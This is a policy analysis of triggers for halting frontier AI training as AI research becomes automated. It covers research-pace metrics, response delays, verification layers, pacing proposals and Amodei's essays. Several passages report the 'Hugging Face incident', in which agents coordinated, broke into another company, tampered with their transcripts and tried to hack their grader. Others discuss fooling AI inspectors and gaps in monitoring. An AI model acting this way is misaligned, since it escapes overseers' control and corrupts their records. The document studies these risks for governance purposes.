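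Anthropic tested Mythos Preview's judgement on 129 moments that it had deliberately picked because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. The model's decisions beat the researchers' own 64% of the time. Because of how the moments were picked, the test is useful for comparing one model with the next, but it doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the people it works with.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Staff chose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate could fall if they handed over harder ones, even while the agents improved.

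None of these numbers would make a good trigger on its own. An agent could write all of a company's code while research went no faster, because everyone was waiting for computing time.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies and outside organisations track a wider set of metrics. One is the share of research spending that goes on capital, such as computers, instead of people. If AI takes over researchers' work, this share should rise. It could also rise because a company bought a lot of chips, so the metric is useful only alongside other evidence, such as how researchers spend their time. A team that used to spend most of the week coding and now spends it reviewing agents' work has automated part of its work.

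The paper also recommends counting incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight. This measures whether people are keeping control of the research rather than how fast it goes. A company might reasonably stop training after a run of serious incidents even if its research were moving at an ordinary pace.

### Ability tests and the problem of judgement

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

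A time horizon is an attractive trigger because it can be measured on public models without a company's private records. If developers agreed to halt when it reached two months of full-time work, or about 330 hours, models would cross that threshold around the end of 2027 at the current rate of growth.

Measurement gets harder as models improve. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. Timing each skilled person on a 27-hour task takes more than three working days, and on a two-month task it would take two months. METR has had to rely partly on estimates for its longest tasks. Models may therefore reach a threshold before anyone has built a test that can detect it.

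The choice of tasks also matters. Time horizons mostly come from tasks that a computer can check, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reports results on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

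These results suggest a problem with OpenAI's leading indicator. A model that can't design one useful evaluation is not a superhuman research scientist, yet Anthropic's research seems to have sped up considerably with models that have this weakness. A threshold meant to give early warning could therefore be crossed after the acceleration, because it requires abilities that the acceleration doesn't need.

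A safer trigger would use ability and pace together, as Davidson does, and set the ability test low. It would sometimes fire too early, but the company could then investigate, which would do much less harm than finding out that the threshold was crossed two years' worth of progress ago.

### How tests for misuse compare

Misuse tests can include a control group, which measures of research pace lack. Suppose testers recruit 60 volunteers with basic biology training and ask them to plan a difficult laboratory procedure. Half can use the model and half can use only the internet. If those with the model get 45 of 100 steps right on average and the others get 30, the difference is a fair estimate of how much the model helped. Measuring how much AI sped up Anthropic's research last year in the same way would require a second company with the same staff and computers but no AI, and none exists.

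Developers already run tests of this sort. According to METR, Anthropic ran trials to see how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, and tested how well the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, whereas the ordinary pace of AI research is hard to measure once AI is part of it.

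The results still need much interpretation. Testers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use written plans or harmless substitutes. Someone who can write a good plan may fail in the laboratory, where much depends on practical skill. Meta's framework addresses this with a criterion based on whether small groups with low or moderate skill could consistently carry out complex laboratory work, but that is slower and more expensive to test. A volunteer working for an afternoon may also do worse than someone determined to cause harm who has a year.

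The thresholds also don't give a number. A model crosses Anthropic's lower weapons threshold if it could "significantly" help, and OpenAI's if its help is "meaningful". In the example above, people could disagree about whether 15 extra steps out of 100 is significant, especially if nobody in either group completed the whole procedure. With only 30 people in each group, the true difference might also be much larger or smaller.

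Still, testers can reduce these uncertainties by recruiting more people or using more realistic tasks. A government institute that doubted a company's result could rerun the trial with its own volunteers and the same model. But to repeat METR's assessment of Anthropic, the institute would need Anthropic's internal records, and it would still have only one company's history to study.

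## How acceleration shortens the time to verify and respond

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring its research, which continued throughout. The company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, so by the time METR had an answer, the models had improved by about as much as they used to in 22 weeks.

With any trigger for automated research, developers make more progress before the response is complete when research is faster. Someone has to notice that a developer may have crossed the threshold, someone outside the company has to check, and the people in charge have to decide what to do and carry it out. The response time is the total of these four steps.

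### How long each step takes

Detection can be slow for anyone outside the company. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues), Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Public benchmarks may not help much. In August 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) noted that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up. Only three months later, METR found a near doubling at Anthropic. Epoch's data cover the whole industry, which may explain part of the difference.

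The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, might shorten this step. According to Fist and colleagues, it would require developers to report an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. The word "unprompted" could leave a serious gap, because staff usually ask a model to do the research.

Outside verification takes from days to months. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the public figures with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, while its American counterpart had a week. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 took three weeks. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. Evaluators with too little time may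 have nothing useful to report. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it would have needed much longer to develop the experiments.

Working out what is happening across a company takes longer than evaluating a single model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. The assessment ran for four weeks from mid-February, but the report came out in May. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If assessments are about nine months apart, a company that crosses a threshold just after one might not face another for almost nine months.

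The best timeline for a real threshold comes from METR's review of Anthropic's July 15 models, published on November 5. METR's staff arrived after four weeks and spent eleven weeks at the company, and the review was published a week later, 16 weeks in all.

A company can decide quickly. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Anthropic says that one company could pause immediately, so a week or two seems realistic for a company to decide on a halt and carry it out on its own.

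Several governments would need far longer to agree on a halt to frontier training. Nobody has negotiated one, so there is no precedent. Anthropic points to the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that rivals can verify an agreement, but adds that such arrangements took decades to build. Assuming that governments could agree within a year is therefore optimistic. Carrying out the agreement would take more time, because each side would want to confirm that the others had stopped.

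### How much progress fits into the delay

If the pace holds steady, the calculation is simple:

progress before the response takes hold = pace multiplier × response time

The answer is in weeks or years of progress at the old pace. The table applies it to some of the delays above.

| Delay | Length | Progress at 2 times the old pace | Progress at 10 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test of one model, short | 1 week | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
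| Outside test of one model, EU code's minimum | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 40 weeks |
| METR's work at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 22 weeks | About 2 years |
| From the July models to METR's published review | 16 weeks | 32 weeks | About 3 years |
| International negotiation (assumed) | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |

According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks in March 2024 that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take 12 hours. If research ran at ten times the old pace, that progress would take about ten weeks. Assessors could start work on a model like Opus 3 and finish when the company had one like Opus 4.6. Their findings might be correct but apply to a model that no longer mattered much.

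The steps also add up. For one company, the 16 weeks from the July models to METR's review and the two weeks to decide and act total 18 weeks. In that time, research at twice the old pace would make what used to be about eight months of progress, and at ten times the old pace about three and a half years. Adding a year of negotiation raises those totals to about 2.7 years and 13 years.

The delay is worse if the pace is still rising. In the earlier example of an accelerating developer, the growth constant c was 0.6 per year. If the pace multiplier is m when the delay starts and the delay lasts T years, adding up the progress along the way gives

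progress = (1/c) × ln(1 / (1 − m·c·T))

If progress starts at twice the old pace and keeps accelerating, an eleven-week assessment covers 25 weeks of progress at the old pace, instead of the 22 it would cover if the pace stayed constant. The difference is small because the pace has little time to rise. If progress starts at four times the old pace, the same assessment covers 61 weeks instead of 44. At ten times, the formula reaches the impossible infinite pace described earlier before the eleven weeks are up.

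Research can accelerate much more during a year of negotiation. If it were running at twice the old pace when the talks began, it would reach ten times the old pace after eight months. If long training runs or a shortage of chips then held it there, the year would produce as much progress as six years at the old pace, rather than the two years' worth that negotiators had reasonably expected at the start.

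### What inspectors could check

Inspectors might have to establish that a developer has crossed the threshold, or that it has obeyed a halt. To establish that it has crossed the threshold, they need evidence about its research, such as test results, staff time and records of what the agents did. Most verification proposals track computer chips, so they are better suited to checking that a developer has obeyed a halt.

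The most detailed of these, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), covers computing on the scale of thousands of advanced chips running for months. A developer would declare what its chips were doing, and inspectors would check that the declarations were true, that the declared work followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared large-scale work and that there were no hidden data centres. Anyone trying to cheat would have to get past only one of these checks. If inspectors would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only three times in ten, a cheat would have a better chance with a hidden data centre.

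Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own. A trigger for automated research is unusually hard for them to verify. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips in a known data centre and says they all serve customers, but a quarter of them run agents improving its next model. Inspectors would have to tell the two kinds of work apart.

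Inspectors could track a random sample of chips from the factory to the scrapyard, and satellite images might reveal an undeclared building. These methods can show that chips are where they should be, but not what they are being used for.

One of the six layers uses sensors that measure the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Fist and colleagues explain that large training runs produce big, coordinated peaks in power use, while running a finished model for users draws less power more evenly. Sensors might therefore detect a forbidden training run, although nobody knows whether they would still work if the developer disguised it. Research agents would be much harder to detect. An agent that writes training code and an agent that writes a customer's payroll program are both finished models producing text, so their power use should look about the same. The agents' experiments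 do involve training, but small ones could be indistinguishable from measurement error.

Inspectors can also use sensors to check whether a developer has declared all its computation. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If the developer declares 6.2 million and the power readings suggest that the chips were never idle, a million chip-hours are missing, enough to keep about 1,400 chips busy all month. This check won't detect research that the developer declares as serving customers, because the total will still match.

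Inspectors have to look at the work to catch that lie. In the same layer, they could rerun random pieces of the declared work on chips that both sides trust and check whether the results nearly match. The declarations would include the models' inputs and outputs, so inspectors could see whether an agent had been doing payroll or editing training code. Developers might still invent records for work they never did, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for such fakes among the unsolved problems.

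These records would also contain trade secrets and customers' private conversations. To protect these, Fist and colleagues describe having a trusted AI system read the records, report only whether the developer broke the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. They expect a constant contest between the two sides, because the developer might plant text in the records to trick the AI inspector. Even an inspector that wasn't tricked would find some cases unclear. For example, a paying customer might be another AI company using the agents to improve its own models.

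Network taps, another layer of verification, would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers and compare it with the owner's declarations. They could reveal more about the chips' work than power readings can, and inspectors could add some versions to existing data centres. But nobody has yet shown how to use this data to prove that a group of chips did only the work its owner declared.

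The fullest records would come from the chips themselves. Security features could make each chip run only approved system software and sign a certificate stating which model, code and data it used. An agent could not easily alter such a record. Ordinary logs are less safe, and Chan and colleagues report that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts. But current chips are probably not secure enough. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component, and hardware flaws often cannot be fixed after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

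The remaining three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, all of which rely on people. They need the least new technology and are the best at judging what AI agents are being used for, because a researcher knows whether the agents are working on the next model. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Automation makes violations harder to detect this way, because a project that once needed 200 engineers might need only ten, leaving fewer people who could report it.

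The table shows how soon each layer could work, following Baker and colleagues. The answers in the last column are inferences from how each layer operates.

| Layer | How soon | Can it tell AI research from customers' work? |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Soon, with little preparation | Yes, if someone who knows comes forward |
| Staff interviews | Soon, with little preparation | Yes, if staff are honest |
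| National intelligence | In use already for other purposes | Sometimes, with a source inside |
| Sensors and repeated samples of work | After more research, on existing chips | Sensors alone, no; repeated samples, if the records are genuine |
| Network taps | After more research; the strongest need new hardware | Possibly, if inspectors can interpret the data |
| Security features in chips | Probably last, as chips may need replacing | Probably, if the features are secure |

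Nobody has built the full verification system, so any timetable is a guess. Whistleblower programmes might take months to set up, sensors and taps a year or more, and secure chips several years. A year after Baker and colleagues published their proposals, Fist and colleagues optimistically estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working in the field. A good prototype cluster for testing might cost tens of millions of dollars.

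Until better tools exist, governments that wanted a reliable halt would probably need to carry out large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. A shutdown is fairly easy to check because power use drops. But it would also cut off every hospital and business using the same chips, so governments would be much slower to order one.

### Why misuse can often wait

A delay in verification does less harm when the danger is misuse than when it is AI research automation, provided the model is kept secure. Suppose testers need eleven weeks to find out whether a new model can help a novice make a pathogen. If the developer keeps the model from customers during that time, it does not become more dangerous. Thieves and malicious insiders remain a risk, but the developer can give the testers another month if they need one.

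Withholding a model from release doesn't delay automated research unless the developer also keeps the model out of its own research. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period does this, but it is only half the time the EU code gives as appropriate for most tests. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended would be about long enough for an assessment like METR's. The developer could still use older models for research during the wait, so progress would slow but not stop.

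The comparison reverses once a model's weights are stolen. If a developer takes four weeks to notice the theft of a model for designing pathogens, the thief may already have passed on copies that even an immediate response cannot recall. A late halt to automated research can still prevent the next model, but the most important measures against stolen weights have to be taken before the theft.

Faster research also indirectly makes misuse harder to manage. Chan and colleagues worry that models that can help with biological weapons could arrive before safeguards against misuse are ready. Each round of testing might still take four weeks, but dangerous new capabilities would arrive more often.

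### Could AI speed up the response too?

The delays above come from people working at ordinary speed, and AI could speed up their work as well as the developers'. If assessors and research both became ten times faster, the assessors would not fall further behind.

Defence can most plausibly keep pace with attack where the work is digital. In cybersecurity, Chan and colleagues think both could move at the speed of AI. But they point out that a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. Even in cybersecurity, defence can be delayed by work that people have to do. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, the company's programme for finding and fixing them. Finding flaws had become easy, so repairing them was now the slow part.

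Verification has similar slow parts. METR used Anthropic's models for much of its data analysis, and the assessment still took eleven weeks. If half of that time went to interviews, discussions about redactions and deciding what the evidence meant, the assessment would take five and a half weeks even with instant data analysis. Research moving at ten times the old pace would make about a year's worth of progress, by the old standard, in that time. To limit that progress to 22 weeks' worth, METR would have to finish the whole assessment in about 15 days.

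Assessors may also not want to rely on a developer's own model to check that developer's research. They could use another company's model, but the developer might not want to give a competitor's system access to its secrets.

AI will probably shorten the response time, but not by as much as it speeds up research. Governments could save more time by making decisions in advance. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing emergency plans for several versions of extreme AI progress, which officials would put into effect as evidence came in. A year spent negotiating a plan doesn't delay the response if the plan is finished before anyone crosses the threshold.

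Another reply is that physical constraints will still leave time to verify and respond. Frontier training runs take months, so an eleven-week assessment that started alongside one could finish before the new model existed. Effects outside the company could take even longer. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI systems far better than people might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. As Anthropic puts it, more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

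Limits on training runs and chip supplies are a good reason to doubt the most extreme figures in the table. If they hold research to two or three times the old pace, an eleven-week assessment is inconvenient but still useful. They are a weaker reason to worry less about the danger itself, because developers keep improving a model after its main training run, and some kinds of harm need no factory or laboratory. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used existing computers to coordinate over a makeshift message board and break into another company.

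### How early the trigger has to be

The response has to start before the danger arrives, so the trigger must come before the danger by at least as much progress as developers can make during the response. If research moves at twice the old pace, a four-month response requires a margin of eight months of progress at the old pace. If research then speeds up to ten times the old pace, developers will use up that margin in about three and a half weeks. A margin that was sensible when the rule was written can therefore become far too small before anyone applies the rule.

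Suppose the danger begins when research reaches ten times its starting pace, which takes 18 months in the accelerating example. A company that needs four months to respond must set its trigger to fire by month 14, when the pace is about 3.3 times its starting level. A trigger set at double the starting pace would meet that deadline with some time to spare.

If the response also needs a year of negotiation, the trigger has to fire by month two. The pace would then have risen by only 11%, which nobody could detect. METR's estimate for Anthropic had a much wider margin of error, even after eleven weeks with internal data. A trigger based on observed pace therefore cannot give unprepared governments enough warning. They would need to base it on what models can do, well before full automation, or agree on the terms beforehand. Anthropic says those terms would have to cover what starts the pause,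 what ends it and who settles disputes. Agreeing on them in advance might bring the response time back down towards four months, if the inspectors' equipment were also in place.

An early trigger will sometimes fire when there is no danger. If each false alarm stopped frontier training for six weeks and three in four alarms were false, developers would lose 18 weeks of training for every real danger they caught. But if progress were ten times faster than before, responding four months late would allow as much progress as previously took more than three years.

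That comparison favours the early trigger, but it omits what people lose during a false alarm. Fist and colleagues warn that slowing AI could delay economic growth and cures for diseases. They suggest moving computers and staff from the riskiest research to serving customers, building new applications and working on safety. This would considerably reduce the losses from a false alarm, because the computers would still be doing useful work.

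The first response could also be smaller than a halt. For unclear evidence of a violation, Baker and colleagues describe steps that escalate from a request for clarification to focused investigations, more intrusive checks and temporary pauses. An early trigger could similarly start an outside assessment and bar the developer from using its newest model for research until the assessment was finished. If the assessors found nothing, the developer would have lost some weeks of help from one model. To stop a developer from dragging out the assessment, the rule would need a deadline after which training halts unless the assessors have cleared it.

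## Whether a training halt is the response that fits

An outside assessment, or a ban on using the newest model for research, would disrupt a developer much less than a training halt. The argument for tying a halt to automated research has four premises:

1. The danger from AI research automation arises before the developer releases the model.
2. Measures at release therefore do not prevent it.
3. A training halt does prevent it.
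4. No less costly measure prevents it as well.

If all four premises are true, a training halt is the right response to this trigger. Showing that this trigger fits a halt better than any other also requires showing that each of the others fails at least one premise. Most misuse triggers fail the first two, apart from hard cases such as weights that a developer can't secure.

A halt may fit a trigger based on a model's behaviour even better. Suppose a model starts breaking into other companies' computers during its own reinforcement learning. Stopping the training ends the attack at once, which is a more direct remedy than a halt can offer for automated research. So the argument can show at most that automated research is the capability a halt fits best.

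### Harm before release

Fist and colleagues distinguish two ways automated research could be dangerous. It could weaken people's oversight of how companies make new models, and it could make other dangers arrive sooner. The first premise is clearly true of weaker oversight, because a model that tampers with its successor's training data does so inside the company.

A training halt only partly fits dangers that arrive early. Suppose automated research produces a model that can help design viruses in 2027 instead of 2030. Outsiders still couldn't use it until the company released it or somebody stole it, so filters and vetting would work as usual, but people would have had three fewer years to improve them.

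The second premise is therefore a little too strong, since measures at release would still prevent some of the harm, though less as progress got faster. In Fist and colleagues' most worrying scenario, jumps in ability as large as the one that came with Claude Mythos would arrive every week or every day. Testers would still be checking the safeguards for one model when the next appeared.

### Research that continues during a training halt

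A bigger problem with the third premise is that the model that crosses the threshold already exists. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, learns in April that it has crossed the threshold, and stops all frontier training. In May the model can still write code, run small experiments and look for cheaper ways to train its successor. Staff can save its findings and use them when the halt ends.

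This could be a lot of work. Anthropic's AI systems completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite.

If software efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, it would be 2.5 times as high after a six-month halt. At twice that rate, it would be more than six times as high. The first model trained after the halt would benefit from all those improvements at once, so it would be a larger jump than usual. The real gain would probably be smaller, because researchers learn some things only from large training runs.

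Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate that this pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The exact figure depends on his group's assumptions about how AI progress works, but it is hard to dispute that a six-week delay to one stage of training delays dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks if everything else continues.

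A training halt also works better against some dangers of automated research than others. While it lasts, it prevents a faulty successor from being trained. It does not stop an existing agent from misusing the company's computers. It also leaves a small group's secret capabilities in place, though it may stop the group's lead from growing.

An effective halt therefore has to cover internal use as well. The developer would have to keep its newest model out of research on more capable models and limit the experiments run by staff and older models. It would also have to stop any reinforcement learning that made the newest model more capable. Such reinforcement learning already counts as frontier training, but a company that had only delayed pretraining could continue it.

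With this addition, the third premise is true of the dangers from the next model. But the addition also helps the other side, because if limits on internal use provide much of the protection, perhaps a developer could adopt them and keep training.

### Monitoring and isolation

The least disruptive alternative to a halt is to monitor research agents and stop any that misbehave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes adding outside evaluators who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. They would examine both the training process and the finished models, and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic has committed to having such evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

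Monitoring lets research continue at full speed, which is also a weakness because evaluators can only judge work they have the time to read and the expertise to understand.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring certain tests and uses of research agents to take place on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside world. This would make an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in much harder, and it would help protect the weights from theft. But isolation would not remove a fault that an agent had planted in the new model, and the company eventually wants to take that model out of isolation and use it.

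Developers should do both, and both are much less disruptive than a halt. But neither solves the problem of a faulty successor that passes its tests, or of research that moves too fast for people to check.

### Limits on research and "pacing"

A government could also limit research directly. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing ways to pause particular research workloads, with help from data centre operators. Lifland favours a cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. For example, a company with 10,000 chips might be allowed to use 2,000 for research and required to serve customers with the rest.

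A cap limits the experiments that a halt to training alone would miss, and the government can tighten it gradually. A cap of zero would halt AI research completely. But a fixed cap gets looser as software improves. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the same 2,000 chips could run about six times as many agents after a year, so the government would have to keep lowering the cap. Inspectors would also have to distinguish research from customers' work, which is difficult with current methods.

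Many people now use "pacing" to mean slowing AI without stopping it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) compares pacing to flattening the curve. Developers would go faster when security and society's defences were good enough, and slower when going faster would overwhelm them. But he complains that nobody knows what this would mean in practice, which lets supporters promise benefits that no actual policy would deliver.

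Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, give one of the more specific definitions. Officials would first identify which kinds of automated research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safer work.

This policy could appeal to people who disagree about how fast AI will improve. Someone who expects no great acceleration should think that companies will rarely cross the threshold, so the policy would do little to hold them back. Fist and colleagues add that under their version of pacing, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

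The difficulty is how strongly to encourage the companies. A tax break probably won't persuade a company to give up research that it thinks will decide who leads the industry. A penalty large enough to move all the chips off that research would in effect halt it. Pacing of this kind could therefore be much milder than a halt or nearly equivalent to one, depending on details that Fist and colleagues leave open.

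### Amodei's two essays

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He also thought that if this continued unchecked, AI progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

The other reason was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task and whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. They also tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but he believed more capable agents that were equally misaligned could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars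 of damage.

Under his plan, companies would first let in outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Developers would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. He wrote that this pacing did not mean halting training.

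He also explained why he had changed his mind since 2023, when many people called for a pause. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thought researchers would have had little use for the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can teach researchers far more, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

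The second essay, published on November 30, proposes five elements for a law. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and companies would have to give outside evaluators access. The other two elements are a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and pacing the frontier. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

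Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Amodei rejects a general halt that would apply whatever the models can do and however well companies protect them, but this leaves room for a conditional one. According to Lifland, Amodei sees more promise than Lifland does in "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a rule is a training halt with a trigger. Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop has no such trigger because it includes no condition that an outsider could check.

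The deeper disagreement is about how much time safety needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that careful work and moderate caution will make the risks small. Lifland expects that making them very small would take many years of slower progress. A series of short delays might be enough if Amodei is right, but would fall far short if Lifland is.

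Anthropic had already acted on some of these ideas. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay to pretraining. The Straits Times reports that the company used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic gave up anything by pausing. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a pause that was mostly fake. The evaluators inside the company may be able to determine whether the pause held back its work, and the security repairs are useful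 either way.

### How much time a waiting period buys

Amodei's speed limit is a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. It would apply to significantly more capable models and last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. He proposes it as a way to distinguish routine uses of AI in research from a model that builds its successor without anyone intervening or understanding what it did.

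A waiting period is also simpler than a threshold on the pace of research, because nobody has to measure the pace. Inspectors would need to know when training ended and whether the new model counted as significantly more capable.

The slowdown depends on how much work older models can do during the wait. If it normally takes 90 days to get from one model to the next, and research stops completely during the wait, a 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 104 days and slow progress by about 13%. A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 40% to 50%. In practice, staff and older models would keep working, so the slowdown would be smaller.

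Lifland accounts for this continuing work in his projections. He also assumes that the waiting period begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous.

| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

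A waiting period delays full automation by about its own length, and in most cases it delays the later milestone by a little under twice its length. All the figures are very uncertain. If the pattern held for longer periods, delaying the later milestone by a year would take a waiting period of six or seven months.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment and may lengthen it. Anthropic decides which of its models advance the frontier and are therefore subject to the delay. If it improved a model in many small steps, it could argue that none was large enough to count, and the real delay would be shorter than Lifland's. The rule covers only research aimed at making future models more capable, so safety researchers can use the new model immediately.

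### Häggström's objection

After the September essay, Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei's plan was to slow to about 50 km/h when the driver needed to stop. After reading the second essay, he decided 85 would have been a better figure.

Häggström supports this with a calculation. Suppose it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. If there is a 14-day wait before each generation and no progress happens during the waits, people gain 84 days. He considers even 84 days optimistic, and Lifland's projections suggest he is right, since older models would keep working during the waits.

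By the same calculation, waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would give a delay of about a year to a year and a half, close to the extra time that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's experiment would therefore provide less than a quarter of the shortest delay he had in mind, even on generous assumptions.

Häggström also argues on moral grounds that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever competitors do. He belongs to a camp that wants companies to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

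The fog comparison has only one car, but if Anthropic stopped, other companies could still cause a catastrophe. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, supposes hypothetically that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance if someone else does. Anthropic would then make the world less safe by dropping out, unless its example persuaded the others to be much more careful. Häggström's side thinks a dramatic stop might do that. But Anthropic has billions of dollars at stake, so it is not a neutral judge of whether the world is safer with it in the lead.

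Häggström may also underrate the waiting period relative to Anthropic's other measures. By Lifland's estimates, waiting 14 days after every model would push back full automation by about two weeks, while the six-week pretraining delay would push it back by only two or three days. The waiting period also gives the company practice in following such a rule, and it could lengthen the wait later.

Still, RogerDearnaley's argument is about stopping, and it is a weaker defence of waiting only 14 days. During a longer wait, Anthropic could keep training and selling models and using older ones for research, so it would stay in the race. It would lose some ground, but Amodei himself warned that agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and Häggström is right that two weeks is a very small response to that.

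### A legal limit on capability growth

Congress could require companies to slow down together, so that none lost ground by being careful. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to this. Three members of the House, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of it in November 2026 and then a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the act as the first bill to address pacing and recursive self-improvement directly.

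Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". It could also require limits on the inputs to frontier model development, possibly including computing power, and set a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use and before release.

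Suppose a limit on growth allows models to gain no more than 20 points a year on some index of their abilities. A company produces a model that is 15 points better than its last one after only six months. At the permitted rate, that gain should have taken nine months, so the company has to wait three more months before it trains anything stronger. The limit halts training only when progress is faster than the permitted rate, and a larger jump leads to a longer halt.

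One problem is that a company can't know exactly how capable a model will be until it has trained it. By then, the company could use the model for research during the three months unless the rule also restricted internal use. The result would also depend heavily on the index. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable choices, and a company facing a legal limit would have reason to prefer choices that made its progress look slow.

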